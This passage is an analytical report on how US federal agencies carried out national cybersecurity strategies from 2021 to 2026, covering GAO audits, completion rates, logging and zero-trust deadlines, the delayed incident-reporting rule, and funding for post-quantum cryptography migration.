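The strategy had 27 objectives under five pillars, which ranged from defending critical infrastructure to forging international partnerships. It called for the organisations most able to protect cyberspace to take on more of the responsibility, and for stronger incentives for long-term investment in security. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) turned the objectives into 69 initiatives led by 18 agencies.

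Each entry in the plan describes the work, quotes the matching passage of the strategy, and gives the responsible agency, any contributing agencies and a completion date.

Under Initiative 1.2.2, for example, a council of senior officials was to review the agencies that look after particular sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy or water, and send a recommendation to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks, was responsible for the initiative. The completion date was "1Q FY24", the first quarter of the US fiscal year, which ran from October to December 2023. In January 2024 an auditor could have asked CISA whether the Secretary had the recommendation.

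ONCD also tracked the work more closely than the National Security Council had tracked the 2019 plan. According to GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024), ONCD staff met monthly with the officials in charge at each agency, kept interim milestones that the public plan left out, and could escalate disagreements to deputy secretaries.

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (May 2024) lists 100 initiatives, the original 69 plus 31 new ones. That total includes finished initiatives, so fewer than 100 remained.

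### What does "33 of 36" count?

By the end of March 2024, 36 of the original 69 initiatives had come due. Agencies had completed 33 of them (92 per cent) and were still working on the other three, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Version 2 of the National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2024). ONCD staff had earlier told GAO that agencies had finished 10 of the 11 initiatives due by September 2023, which is about the same rate.

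This is a far better result than any recorded for an earlier cyber strategy, but it comes with three qualifications. First, ONCD assessed its own work, and GAO repeated the earlier figure without checking each initiative. Second, the 92 per cent includes initiatives finished late, so one that was due in December and finished in April would still count as a success in May. Third, the White House defined "completed initiatives" in the second plan as those with a completion date of March 2024 or earlier, which, read literally, includes the three that were not complete.

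The content of the initiatives matters more than any of this. The table classifies nine initiatives whose product can be identified from the two plans, the May 2024 announcement or GAO's audit.

| Initiative | What completing it involved | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Align budget guidance with the strategy | A joint ONCD and OMB memo, dated 27 June 2023 | Document |
| Publish a cyber workforce and education strategy | A strategy, published on 31 July 2023 | Document |
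| Publish an updated Defense Department cyber strategy | A classified strategy, with a public summary in September 2023 | Document |
| Recommend how to assign agencies to infrastructure sectors | A recommendation to the Secretary of Homeland Security | Document |
| Discourage safe havens for ransomware criminals | An international engagement plan | Document |
| Start an effort to harmonise cyber regulations | A request for public comment and talks among regulators | Group convened |
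| Explore a framework for software liability | A study of possible approaches | Group convened |
| Start a security label for smart devices | The announcement of a voluntary label | Announcement, with a rule to follow |
| Begin running a fund for wireless suppliers | Grants, which passed $140 million by May 2024 | Money awarded |

Five of the nine are documents, and none is a change to a government computer system. The device label comes closest to a rule. The Federal Communications Commission completed an order for it in March 2024, but the label is voluntary for manufacturers.

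The sample isn't random, and it favours documents because they are easy to trace once published. One of the nine could also be among the three late initiatives, which the announcement did not name. But some initiatives that sound like changes to systems were also requests for documents. For instance, the White House asked OMB to lead the writing of a multi-year plan under the heading of modernising civilian agencies' technology.

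Some of the work was also nearly finished when the plan began. The budget memo came out before the plan that called for it, and the workforce strategy followed within weeks. Agencies deserve credit for that work, but the plan can't have caused much of it.

In the second plan, ONCD followed the task to "publish" an updated Defense Department strategy with one to "implement" it, and it added similar follow-up for the workforce strategy and the State Department's international strategy. This was good practice because the plan then covered adoption as well as completion. Software liability fared less well, as the second plan's new initiative to "explore approaches" to a liability framework has exactly the same title as the old one.

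The steps most likely to change what agencies did therefore joined the list in May 2024, eight months before a new president took office.

### GAO's verdict and the argument over outcome measures

GAO audited the strategy and the first plan together and reported in February 2024 that they fully addressed four of the six desirable characteristics: purpose, problem definition, roles, and integration with other plans. They partially addressed the other two because they lacked outcome measures and cost estimates.

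The passes on roles and risk assessment were close. In its draft, GAO faulted the documents for not explaining how agencies would coordinate and settle conflicts. It withdrew the criticism after ONCD described its meetings and procedures, so the pass on roles rests partly on practices outside the published text. GAO passed the documents on risk assessment partly because the plan identified where agencies would need to do risk assessments later, but it said in the same report that this only partially met its 2020 recommendation for such an assessment.

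The main dispute was over how to tell whether the strategy worked. ONCD staff told GAO that their overall measure would be the share of the 69 initiatives that agencies completed on time. GAO wanted measures of results, and offered three examples:

- Agencies could count the warnings they produced from companies' reports of cyber incidents, and survey the recipients about the effect on their security.
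- ONCD could track how many operations against hackers a joint task force ran, and how fast it organised them.
- For the initiative on disrupting ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, ONCD could use figures the Treasury already collected. The reported value of ransomware-related incidents in 2021 was about $886 million.

ONCD agreed with the recommendation to develop outcome measures where suitable, but argued that GAO's examples measured outputs and that measuring cybersecurity outcomes was still an open research problem.

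ONCD was largely right about the warnings and the operations, which are counts of government activity, although a survey of recipients would get closer to effects. It was wrong about the ransomware figure, which measures harm to victims. That figure is flawed, because it would rise if banks reported more incidents and could fall for reasons unrelated to the plan. But it still gives information about harm that a completion rate cannot. If agencies finished all 69 initiatives on time and ransomware losses doubled, ONCD's measure would show complete success.

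GAO lists the recommendation as open, along with a second one on cost estimates, which ONCD rejected. In February 2025, ONCD officials described how they were developing outcome measures. In August 2025, they said they expected to finish this work in the "2026 update" to the implementation plan.

### What survived the change of president?

That remark shows that ONCD officials still regarded the plan as active seven months into President Trump's second term. The plan seems never to have been formally ended, unlike President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. But the White House had promised to update the plan every year, and no 2025 or 2026 version is public. In June 2026 the news list on the White House's *Office of The National Cyber Director* page had two entries, the director's confirmation and a new strategy.

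The May 2024 figure therefore appears to be the last full count. At that point 67 of the 100 initiatives were unfinished, and no final count has been published. It is still possible to trace how the new administration treated the subjects those initiatives covered.

The Trump administration reversed the plan's approach to regulation. Initiative 1.1.2 assigned the National Security Council to lead an effort to set cybersecurity requirements in each critical sector, with a deadline between January and March 2025. Trump took office during that quarter. In June 2025 he signed an order that rolled back Biden-era cyber regulations, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Has a Cyber Strategy. Does It Have a Plan?* (2026). The administration promised to reduce the burden of compliance in its March 2026 strategy. The initiative's named lead and deadline did not protect it from a president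 who disagreed with its aim.

There may have been little regulation to undo, since James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the Biden administration had barely started to act on it by 2024. His comment appears in *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a collection of reactions from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The effort to make software companies liable for insecure products also appears to have lapsed. *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, describes the new strategy as reversing that approach.

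The administration kept other goals. Three of the 2023 initiatives dealt with post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the 2026 strategy calls for agencies to adopt it faster. But in October 2026, GAO found that none of 24 agencies had fully addressed the practices it examined, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). Zero trust, the subject of GAO's November 2026 audit, also remained a goal.

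Several other subjects continued in a new form:

- The Biden plan had initiatives to implement a workforce strategy and promote hiring by skills. The Trump administration proposed an academy to bring together all the government's existing cyber training programmes, The Record reported.
- ONCD's work on harmonising regulations became a promise to streamline them. Both governments wanted fewer overlapping rules, but the Biden administration also wanted new minimum requirements.
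- The Biden plan called for agencies and companies to cooperate more in disrupting hackers. The Trump strategy goes further and offers companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks. By September 2026 the Justice Department was working through rules for companies' part in hacking cybercrime groups, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*, reported.

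The outcome of some initiatives is unclear. CISA had until December 2025 to finish a review of how government and industry share information, which it was to use to develop a model for their cooperation. By March 2026 the agency had lost at least a third of its staff, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). ONCD's public record does not make clear whether CISA finished the review.

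Whether an initiative lasted seems to have depended mostly on whether the new administration wanted the same thing. The regulation and cryptography cases fit this explanation well, but they are only a handful of subjects out of a hundred initiatives, and a full list of outcomes would be a better test.

### The seven-page strategy of March 2026

President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America is seven pages long, with four or five pages of substance. BISI puts the Biden strategy at 39 pages and Trump's 2018 strategy at 40.

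The new strategy has six pillars: shaping adversaries' behaviour, "common sense" regulation, federal networks, critical infrastructure, emerging technologies, and the workforce. The White House (2026) wrote that these "will guide implementation and measures for success", but the strategy assigns no task to any agency. In this it is even less specific than the 2003 strategy, whose appendix gave some departments recognisable tasks.

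Before the strategy came out, Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, defended its short format, telling a conference, "It is not going to be a 100-page document" (ExecutiveGov, 2025). He said it would establish the country's posture and set out the government's goals. Officials also said that the brevity was deliberate and that a detailed plan would follow.

Some outside experts sympathized with this. Lewis wrote that an "overfondness for writing long strategies" instead of implementing them had been a problem in the past. Conrad Prince, a cyber adviser at RUSI, thought the American text conveyed a clearer sense of urgency and priority than Britain's 130-page strategy.

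Moira Bergin, the Democratic staff director of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, called the strategy "disappointing" because it did not set out agencies' responsibilities or give lawmakers any policy or funding requests to evaluate, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Just Security pointed out that the strategy named no existing programmes, whereas earlier strategies had named them partly to signal that they would survive a change of government. Just Security also questioned whether agencies still had enough experienced staff and confirmed leaders to carry out any strategy.

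The argument for a short strategy is sound up to a point. In 2023 the names and dates were in the implementation plan, so a shorter strategy would not have weakened them. But a short strategy makes everything depend on the implementation plan.

### Has the action plan appeared?

No action plan had appeared in public by early December 2026, although officials had been promising one for a year. In November 2025 Cairncross said that a document with action items and deliverables would accompany the strategy. A month later, *White House plans Jan. 1 launch for new Trump cyber strategy* (Friedman, 2025) reported that a planned executive order would direct officials to write the document. ONCD was still drafting it when the strategy came out in March 2026. In April Cairncross said that further implementation steps would come "relatively soon", according to CyberScoop's *Executive orders likely ahead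 in next steps for national cyber strategy* (2026).

The evidence that no action plan had appeared by November is indirect but fairly strong. Cairncross's departure that month prompted several reviews of his record. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) mentioned the seven-page strategy and his office's part in an executive order on AI. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) credited him with overseeing the strategy and setting up pilot programmes. Neither mentioned an action plan, which would have been among his office's main products. The task now falls to Jay Clayton, who is running ONCD until the Senate confirms a new director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

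The plan may not have been abandoned. The White House took nine months to produce the plan for the 2018 strategy, and the 2026 strategy is only now reaching that age. The earlier plan, finished in 2019, was not made public, so officials may have an unpublished one now.

Meanwhile the administration has acted by other means. It issued an executive order on cybercrime and fraud on the day the strategy came out. In August, a White House memorandum on offensive cyber work by private companies set off a debate, which *Cyber 'privateers' or cyber risk?* (Sandle, 2026) describes. ONCD's pilots cover water systems, rural hospitals and defence infrastructure, according to Geller and to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026).

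An executive order binds agencies more firmly than an implementation plan does, so this approach could achieve as much as the Biden plan or more. But an auditor could not repeat the 2024 calculation for the 2026 strategy. The Biden White House could report 33 of 36 because it had published the 36 beforehand. The 2026 strategy has orders and pilots to count, but no public list of what agencies were supposed to have done by now.

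## Do tasks with deadlines get done?

The White House calculated the 92 per cent completion rate for its own 2023 cyber plan. GAO did a separate count for an older document, Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed on 12 May 2021. Agencies did nearly all of the order's tasks that one office could largely finish by itself, such as writing guidance. They did much worse on tasks that required every agency to change its own computer systems.

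The order was partly a response to the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020. Attackers had hidden code in updates to a widely used network management program. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the attackers used it to get into federal systems.

### Tasks for a single office

GAO's *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024) covers 55 requirements drawn from the order's 115 provisions. Each required one or two of three offices to lead or oversee the rest of the government. The offices were CISA, OMB and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The order's last deadline was in May 2022, and GAO reported progress as of March 2024.

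| GAO's rating | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully complete | 49 | 89% |
| Partially complete | 5 | 9% |
| Not complete | 0 | 0% |
| Not applicable | 1 | 2% |

The requirement that did not apply was for OMB to deal with agencies that wanted to depart from a standard procedure for handling cyber incidents, and no agency had asked to. Excluding that requirement, the offices had completed 49 of 54, or 91 per cent, which is very close to the White House's figure for the 2023 plan. Since the two sets of tasks were similar, GAO's count makes the White House's figure more believable.

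However, the 91 per cent includes tasks finished late. OMB issued its instructions to agencies on secure software in September 2022, four months after the last deadline in the order, and GAO still counted them as complete. GAO was also generous about content. The order told a new Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and private experts, to start by reviewing the attack that involved SolarWinds. The board instead reviewed a flaw in a different program, Log4j. GAO counted the requirement as fully met because the government had reviewed SolarWinds separately and the board's report included information from that review.

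The choice of tasks matters more than either of these points. Marisol Cruz Cain, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told Federal News Network that her team picked the 55 requirements it thought most foundational. That is a sensible way to audit leadership, but it left out the duties the order gave to agencies in general, such as adopting zero trust and keeping better logs.

The remaining tasks mostly involved producing or collecting documents. NIST completed all 11 of its software security tasks, nearly all of which were guidelines, definitions, criteria or reports. CISA had to collect a written explanation from every agency that could not fully adopt encryption and multifactor authentication (logging in with more than a password) by the set date, and GAO rated that task as fully complete. An office can therefore finish a task like this on time by documenting that other agencies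 have not finished theirs.

Three of the five partly finished requirements were about money, and OMB was responsible for all three. It could not show that it had analysed the cost of sharing threat information, or that it had worked with agencies on the resources they needed for two other parts of the order. According to GAO's follow-up notes, OMB had still provided no evidence on any of the three by November 2024.

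CISA was responsible for the other two, improving how the review board worked and publishing a list of critical software. It missed its own revised target of September 2023 for the list, though publishing one looks like a job that a single office can finish. CISA doubted the quality of its data and worried about how agencies and companies would interpret the list. GAO did not confirm that the list was out until November 2024.

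### Changes that every agency must make

Event logging records significant activity on a computer system so that staff can notice an intruder or work out afterwards what the intruder did. The order required OMB to write a logging policy for the whole government, which it issued in 2021. The policy rated agencies from tier 0 to tier 3 and required them to reach tier 3 by August 2023. A tier 3 agency meets the logging requirements for all its systems.

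GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) found that three of 23 agencies met the deadline. Three more were at tier 1, and the other 17 were at tier 0. Government Executive (2023) reported that the three that met it were the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture. The first two are small, but Agriculture is very large, so size doesn't fully explain the result.

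Tier 0 is a harsh label because it includes agencies that had met some of the basic requirements. The same audit shows that agencies could change their systems when the target was less demanding. The order called for software that monitors laptops, phones and servers for signs of an attack. All 23 agencies had begun to install it, and 16 reported that it covered at least 80 per cent of their devices. Agencies could meet the 80 per cent target with a fifth of their devices unprotected, but tier 3 allowed no such gap.

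Officials blamed the logging failures on staff shortages and technical difficulties, but extra time did not solve the problem. GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements, and in May 2026, almost three years after the deadline, it still listed all 19 recommendations as open because no agency had supplied enough evidence to close them. Some agencies may have done more than they could document.

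OMB then withdrew the requirement in a memo of 22 May 2026, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2026), credited the 2021 policy with improving agencies' basic capabilities but wrote that parts of it, such as storing vast amounts of data with no clear use, had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. A new administration has an interest in faulting the old one's rules, but 20 of 23 agencies missed the target, which is a reason to suspect that the target was unrealistic. At least one analyst feared that the change would do harm, according to CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*.

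Vought replaced the old deadline with a chain of new ones. CISA had 90 days, until 20 August 2026, to publish a design guide for logging. The clock for all other agencies starts when the guide appears:

- They have 90 days to complete a logging plan.
- They must reach level 1 of a new scale within 120 days, level 2 within 180 days and level 3 within 320 days.

If CISA published on its last permitted day, agencies must reach level 3 by 6 July 2027. If it published late, every other deadline is later too, and only CISA has missed one.

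The new scale lets auditors distinguish an agency with nine good systems and one bad one from an agency with ten bad ones, because agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level. Each system gets the level of its weakest element. For example, a system that meets level 3 on everything else but can retrieve only six months of logs counts as level 1.

Zero trust, a design in which systems check even requests from inside the network, is a much larger change than logging. OMB published a strategy for it in January 2022 and gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet a first set of goals. In fiscal year 2022, OMB and CISA collected implementation plans from 70 agencies, and GAO counted that requirement of the order as complete.

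GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance*, the November 2026 audit, covered the plans of 22 large civilian agencies. By August 2026 almost all had a plan, but only five had addressed all the selected guidance from OMB and NIST. Those five were the Departments of Transportation, Labor and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration, and the Social Security Administration.

GAO compared agencies' planning with the guidance, so one of the 17 may have secure systems but poor records, and one of the five may still have years of work ahead. Press coverage, such as FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026), makes the result sound like a count of agencies that have installed zero trust.

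The missing items still mattered. OMB wanted agencies to document how far each of their most valuable and sensitive systems had moved towards zero trust. FedScoop reported that thirteen agencies had done this fully, six partly and three not at all. An agency that has not recorded the state of its systems will struggle to schedule or budget for improvements. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan and told GAO that it was tracking progress across its many component agencies instead. That could be reasonable for such a large department, but it makes it harder for its leaders to see overall progress.

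Officials gave GAO many reasons for the gaps, including limited staffing and funding. Thirteen of the 17 agencies agreed with GAO's recommendations, and the other four neither agreed nor disagreed.

None of the three agencies that reached the logging target was among the five that did best on zero trust, and all five of those have an open logging recommendation. With groups this small, the lack of overlap could easily be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that a few generally competent agencies meet every deadline and the rest meet none.

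CISA can set deadlines for other civilian agencies through binding operational directives, which sound stronger than OMB's guidance. The Homeland Security inspector general found that more than 75 per cent of civilian agencies had missed the deadline in CISA's directive on cloud security. The inspector general also concluded that CISA lacks the power to make agencies comply, as Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*. Agencies have done no better on quantum-safe encryption, as FedScoop reported in October 2026.

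### Does a deadline in law work better?

Agencies that miss deadlines in orders and guidance might be more likely to meet deadlines set in statute. Congress tried a statutory deadline in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which directs CISA to write a reporting rule for companies in sectors such as energy and water. Once the rule takes effect, the companies it covers will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

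President Biden signed the Act on 15 March 2022. It gave CISA until 15 March 2024 to publish a proposed rule, and 18 months from that publication to issue the final one, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA published its proposal a few weeks late, in April 2024, so the final rule was due in October 2025.

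CISA missed that date too. Two months earlier, the government's regulatory agenda had already moved the final rule to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). In February 2026 CISA invited more comments and scheduled public meetings for March and April, but Homeland Security's funding lapsed and CISA had to postpone them. CISA warned in its notice, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), that funding lapses would probably delay the final rule as well. CISA held the meetings in June, and by July the target for the final rule was September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

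CISA sent the final rule to OMB for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending there on 10 November, more than a year after the legal deadline, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although Congress decided in 2022 that companies should report them too.

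The funding lapse can explain only part of the delay, because the rule was already about five months late when CISA postponed the meetings. The larger problem was disagreement over the content. Many commenters wanted the proposed rule to cover fewer organisations, impose less work and fit better with other reporting rules. In October 2026, Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* listed much the same disputes and advised companies to take unresolved concerns to OMB while they still could.

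Most of the 49 completed tasks from the 2021 order did not impose anything on companies, so it would be unfair to compare them with this rule. A closer match is the order's call for new contract terms that would make government suppliers share information about cyber incidents. CISA recommended wording for those terms, and GAO counted that task as complete. The rule itself was the job of the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules and was outside GAO's tally. The council published a proposed rule in October 2023, about 29 months after the order. CISA's proposal under the 2022 Act took about 25 months.

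Two rules are a small sample, but the legal deadline seems to have made little difference to how quickly the work was done. It may have mattered more for whether a rule survived. The Trump administration withdrew the logging policy with a memo and reversed the Biden plan's approach to regulating critical infrastructure. It could not cancel the incident-reporting rule in the same way, because a statute requires the rule to be issued. Its officials kept working on the rule, though they were late. They may also have narrowed it, but the text of the final version is not public.

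### The task or the date?

The table sets out the audited cases by how much each task depended on other people.

| Task | Whose work or agreement it needed | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and oversee the 2021 order | Mostly the responsible office | May 2022 at the latest | 49 of 55 complete by March 2024 |
| Reach the top logging tier | Technical staff across each agency | August 2023 | 3 of 23 agencies on the date |
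| Meet CISA's cloud security directive | Technical staff across each agency | Set by CISA | Fewer than a quarter of civilian agencies on time |
| Issue the incident-reporting rule | CISA, OMB and, in practice, the affected companies | October 2025, by law | Unfinished on 10 November 2026 |

Whether the responsible office could finish a task on its own best explains why the results in the table differ so much. For the incident-reporting rule, the list of critical software and logging, the office needed other people to do work, or feared how they would react to the result. The number of offices responsible explains less, because CISA alone was responsible for the rule and the list, and both were very late. The deadline can't explain the difference, because every task had one.

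Difficulty probably explains some of these results too. Changing thousands of systems takes longer than writing a memo, and a fairer deadline for logging might have led to a better score. This is hard to separate from the first explanation, because work that involves many people is usually harder. But difficulty alone does not explain why CISA took more than three years to publish a list.

Testing whether deadlines help would require comparing similar tasks with and without them, and the audits offer very little of that. The 2009 review comes closest. Its undated near-term tasks were mostly documents, and the White House reported all of them done, which suggests that agencies will often produce a document even without a deadline. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had met all 13 of the requirements it checked that were due by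 March 2024 under President Biden's AI order. The dates may have helped, but the 2009 record gives some reason to think that agencies would have done much of that work anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

Dates are still useful. GAO could report that 20 agencies had missed the logging target because OMB had specified a level and a month. It could not have been so definite about the undated actions in the 2003 strategy. The failure became part of the public record, and OMB eventually had to either defend the target or change it. That took almost three years, but with an undated goal to "improve logging", OMB might never have had to choose.

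A deadline also shows that an agency is late only if the agency cannot change it. CISA dropped its September 2023 target for the software list without setting a new one. It could not change the October 2025 deadline in the Act, so anyone can work out how overdue the rule is, whatever date appears in the regulatory agenda.

The new logging memo will provide a cleaner comparison than any of these cases because it requires one office to publish a guide and then every agency to reach a standard. By the second half of 2027, GAO should be able to check how late the guide was, if at all, and how many agencies reached level 3.

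## Does work without money lapse?

Agencies blamed shortages of staff or money for falling behind on logging and zero trust. This is plausible, because the officials who write a national strategy cannot fund it. But agencies often finish cheap tasks without new money, and auditors have found serious weaknesses in at least one well-funded programme.

### How a task gets its money

A federal agency usually needs about 18 months to get money for something new. For the 2028 fiscal year, which begins on 1 October 2027, agencies drew up requests in the spring and summer of 2026. They normally send their requests to OMB in September. OMB weighs these against the president's priorities and usually tells each agency in late November what it may ask for. The president's budget is due to Congress on the first Monday in February. Congress, which may ignore the president's figures, then passes appropriations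 laws that set how much each agency may spend and on what.

Congress often fails to pass annual funding by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts. It then usually passes a stopgap law that keeps agencies at about the previous year's level and generally bars them from starting new activities, so even a new task that everyone supports may wait months.

The White House can publish a strategy at any point in this cycle. It issued the 2023 cyber plan in July 2023, when the 2024 budget request was already before Congress. Agencies could first build a budget request around the plan for the 2025 fiscal year, and that money could not arrive before October 2024. But 36 of the 69 initiatives were due by the end of March 2024, so agencies had to do more than half of the plan with money they already had or had already requested. This may help explain why so many of the finished initiatives were documents,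 since an agency can write a report with its existing staff but can't replace thousands of computers that way.

Planners can also leave money out of a plan on purpose. The National Security Council's staff let agencies skip the question of resources for 160 activities in the 2019 plan. This was reasonable for activities such as a meeting or a memo, but an auditor reading the plan could not tell whether an agency had set money aside or hoped to find some later.

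### Should a strategy have a price?

GAO complained in 2024 that the Biden administration had not said what its cyber plan would cost. It accepted that some initiatives did not need a cost estimate, but recommended that ONCD identify those that did and estimate their costs. Without these figures, GAO argued, officials would be unsure whether to invest in a programme.

ONCD rejected the recommendation. Its staff first told GAO that estimating the cost of the entire strategy was unrealistic. In July 2024, ONCD said it could not provide cost estimates for the initiatives because OMB's guidance restricts agencies from publicly disclosing their budget plans for future years. It added that it and OMB already told agencies each year which cybersecurity investments to put first. GAO agreed that this annual guidance was useful but did not withdraw the recommendation.

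The disclosure rule sensibly stops agencies from campaigning for money that the president has not agreed to request. But neither of ONCD's reasons answers GAO's recommendation. GAO had not asked for an estimate of the entire strategy, and it had asked ONCD to develop estimates, not to publish them. ONCD could have let GAO's auditors read the figures in confidence, as National Security Council staff had let them read the 2019 plan.

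In the same month that ONCD cited the disclosure rule, the government published an eleven-year cost estimate that ONCD had made for other cybersecurity work involving every major agency. The difference was that Congress had required that estimate by law.

In August 2025 GAO recorded that the recommendation was still open and that ONCD had sent nothing more about it. The administration has since replaced the strategy without publishing a new plan, so ONCD no longer has a current public list of initiatives whose costs it could estimate. GAO found a similar problem in its 2026 audit of the national quantum strategy, where the planning documents did not specify what resources the programme needed, including infrastructure.

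### The move to quantum-safe encryption

Congress wanted to know the cost of moving to post-quantum cryptography, also called quantum-safe encryption. This move is the best case for studying the effect of funding because it has an official cost estimate, a recent audit and new deadlines.

Most secure connections depend on public-key cryptography, in which each user has a public key and a private key that are mathematically linked. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Today's computers would take far too long to work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could work it out. Post-quantum cryptography instead relies on mathematical problems that experts believe neither kind of computer could easily solve.

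Nobody is known to have built a computer that powerful. According to GAO, most industry experts expect one, possibly as soon as the 2030s, but their estimates vary widely. *Europol and US GAO Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google predicted in March 2026 that it could happen by 2029. Agencies have to act before they know who is right, because an adversary can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it years later.

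OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) explains why the work is expensive. Agencies first have to find every place where they use public-key cryptography, which is built into almost every part of a computer system. They then have to coordinate the change, because a system that has moved to the new encryption cannot open a secure connection with one that hasn't, and many systems will then not send anything. Some older equipment is too slow or has too little memory for the new methods. MeriTalk reported that replacing such equipment accounts for a large part of the estimated cost.

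ONCD projected a total of about $7.1 billion, in 2024 dollars, for 2025 to 2035. The figure covers only the systems that agencies must move first and excludes national security systems, for which other offices were preparing separate estimates. OMB called it a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and told Congress that agencies would update their figures every year.

### What GAO found at 24 agencies

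In November 2022 OMB told agencies to list the vulnerable cryptography on their most important systems and estimate the cost of replacing it, and encouraged them to test the replacements. GAO drew three practices from this guidance (keeping an inventory, identifying funding needs, and testing) and checked the 24 largest civilian and military agencies against them between February 2024 and September 2025.

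According to FedScoop, only one of the 24 agencies had fully addressed any of the three practices, and none had fully addressed all three.

Most of the inventories left out some of the agency's high-impact systems or high-value assets, the two categories OMB wanted agencies to protect first. Some lacked details such as a machine's operating system. One department told GAO it had struggled to design a process because its unclassified systems supported more than 4 million devices.

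These gaps also cast doubt on the $7.1 billion estimate. ONCD built it from agencies' inventories and cost figures, so if the inventories left out important systems, the estimate probably left out the cost of fixing them. Other errors could have inflated it, for instance if agencies counted equipment they would have replaced anyway.

The results look slightly worse than they are. OMB had only encouraged testing, so an agency that ran no tests broke no rule. ONCD told GAO that it had always meant the inventories to become more detailed each year, which is a fair description of how such lists develop. The findings were also more than a year old when GAO published them on 6 October 2026, because it had sent agencies a restricted version in September 2025 and spent the next year working with ONCD on one it could release.

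GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies in the restricted version. Twelve agencies agreed, two agreed in part, seven took no position, one disagreed with three of its four recommendations, and the Interior Department did not reply.

GAO attributed the gaps partly to agencies lacking expertise in cryptography, processes for making inventories and estimating funding needs, and plans for testing. It did not list refused budget requests among these reasons. Many agencies had not properly worked out how much money to ask for.

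Money may still be part of the explanation. Bill Newhouse, a project lead at NIST, said that agencies received no new funding to make the inventories (FedTech, 2026). An agency that can't hire a cryptographer or buy a scanning tool will produce a poor inventory, which makes it hard to justify a request for more money. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* describes smaller agencies as often short of staff, money and expertise. But the department with 4 million devices was not small, and its difficulty was the size of the job.

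The audit therefore gives only moderate support to the idea that unfunded work lapses. Nearly three years after OMB's instructions, agencies had done part of the work and had not dropped it. GAO also had no comparison group of agencies with dedicated funding.

### New deadlines and the same budget

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. It put OMB and the National Cyber Director in charge, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Two days later, on 24 June, OMB gave agencies instructions in its memo *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

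The memo was itself late, even though OMB only had to write guidance. By law, OMB had one year from the adoption of the first standards to tell agencies to write migration plans. NIST published those standards in August 2024, so the guidance was due in August 2025. It came about ten months later.

OMB wants agencies to remove as much of the risk as is feasible by the end of 2030. It set out five phases:

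- In 2026 and 2027, agencies complete their inventories, assess the risks and plan the work.
- In 2027 and 2028, they run pilots and move some of the most important systems.
- From 2028 to 2030, they move the rest of the most important systems to the new method of exchanging keys.
- In 2031, they move the same systems to the new digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program.
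- By 2035, they move everything else.

OMB assumed in the memo that agencies had already used their inventories to identify the old systems that would be too difficult or costly to move. GAO's evidence, which ends nine months before the memo, makes that doubtful for many agencies.

The new dates could also raise the yearly cost. Spread evenly over the eleven years from 2025 to 2035, $7.1 billion is about $650 million a year. If agencies must finish the same systems by 2031 and still have most of the work to do, they need more than $1 billion a year. OMB told them to save money by combining this work with upgrades they had already planned, which should help where the dates match.

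OMB announced no new money in the memo. Each agency's migration plan must estimate the funds and staff the agency needs, and its chief financial officer must help ensure that the annual budget request accurately reflects those needs. This is better than the 2019 cyber plan, in which agencies could leave the estimate blank.

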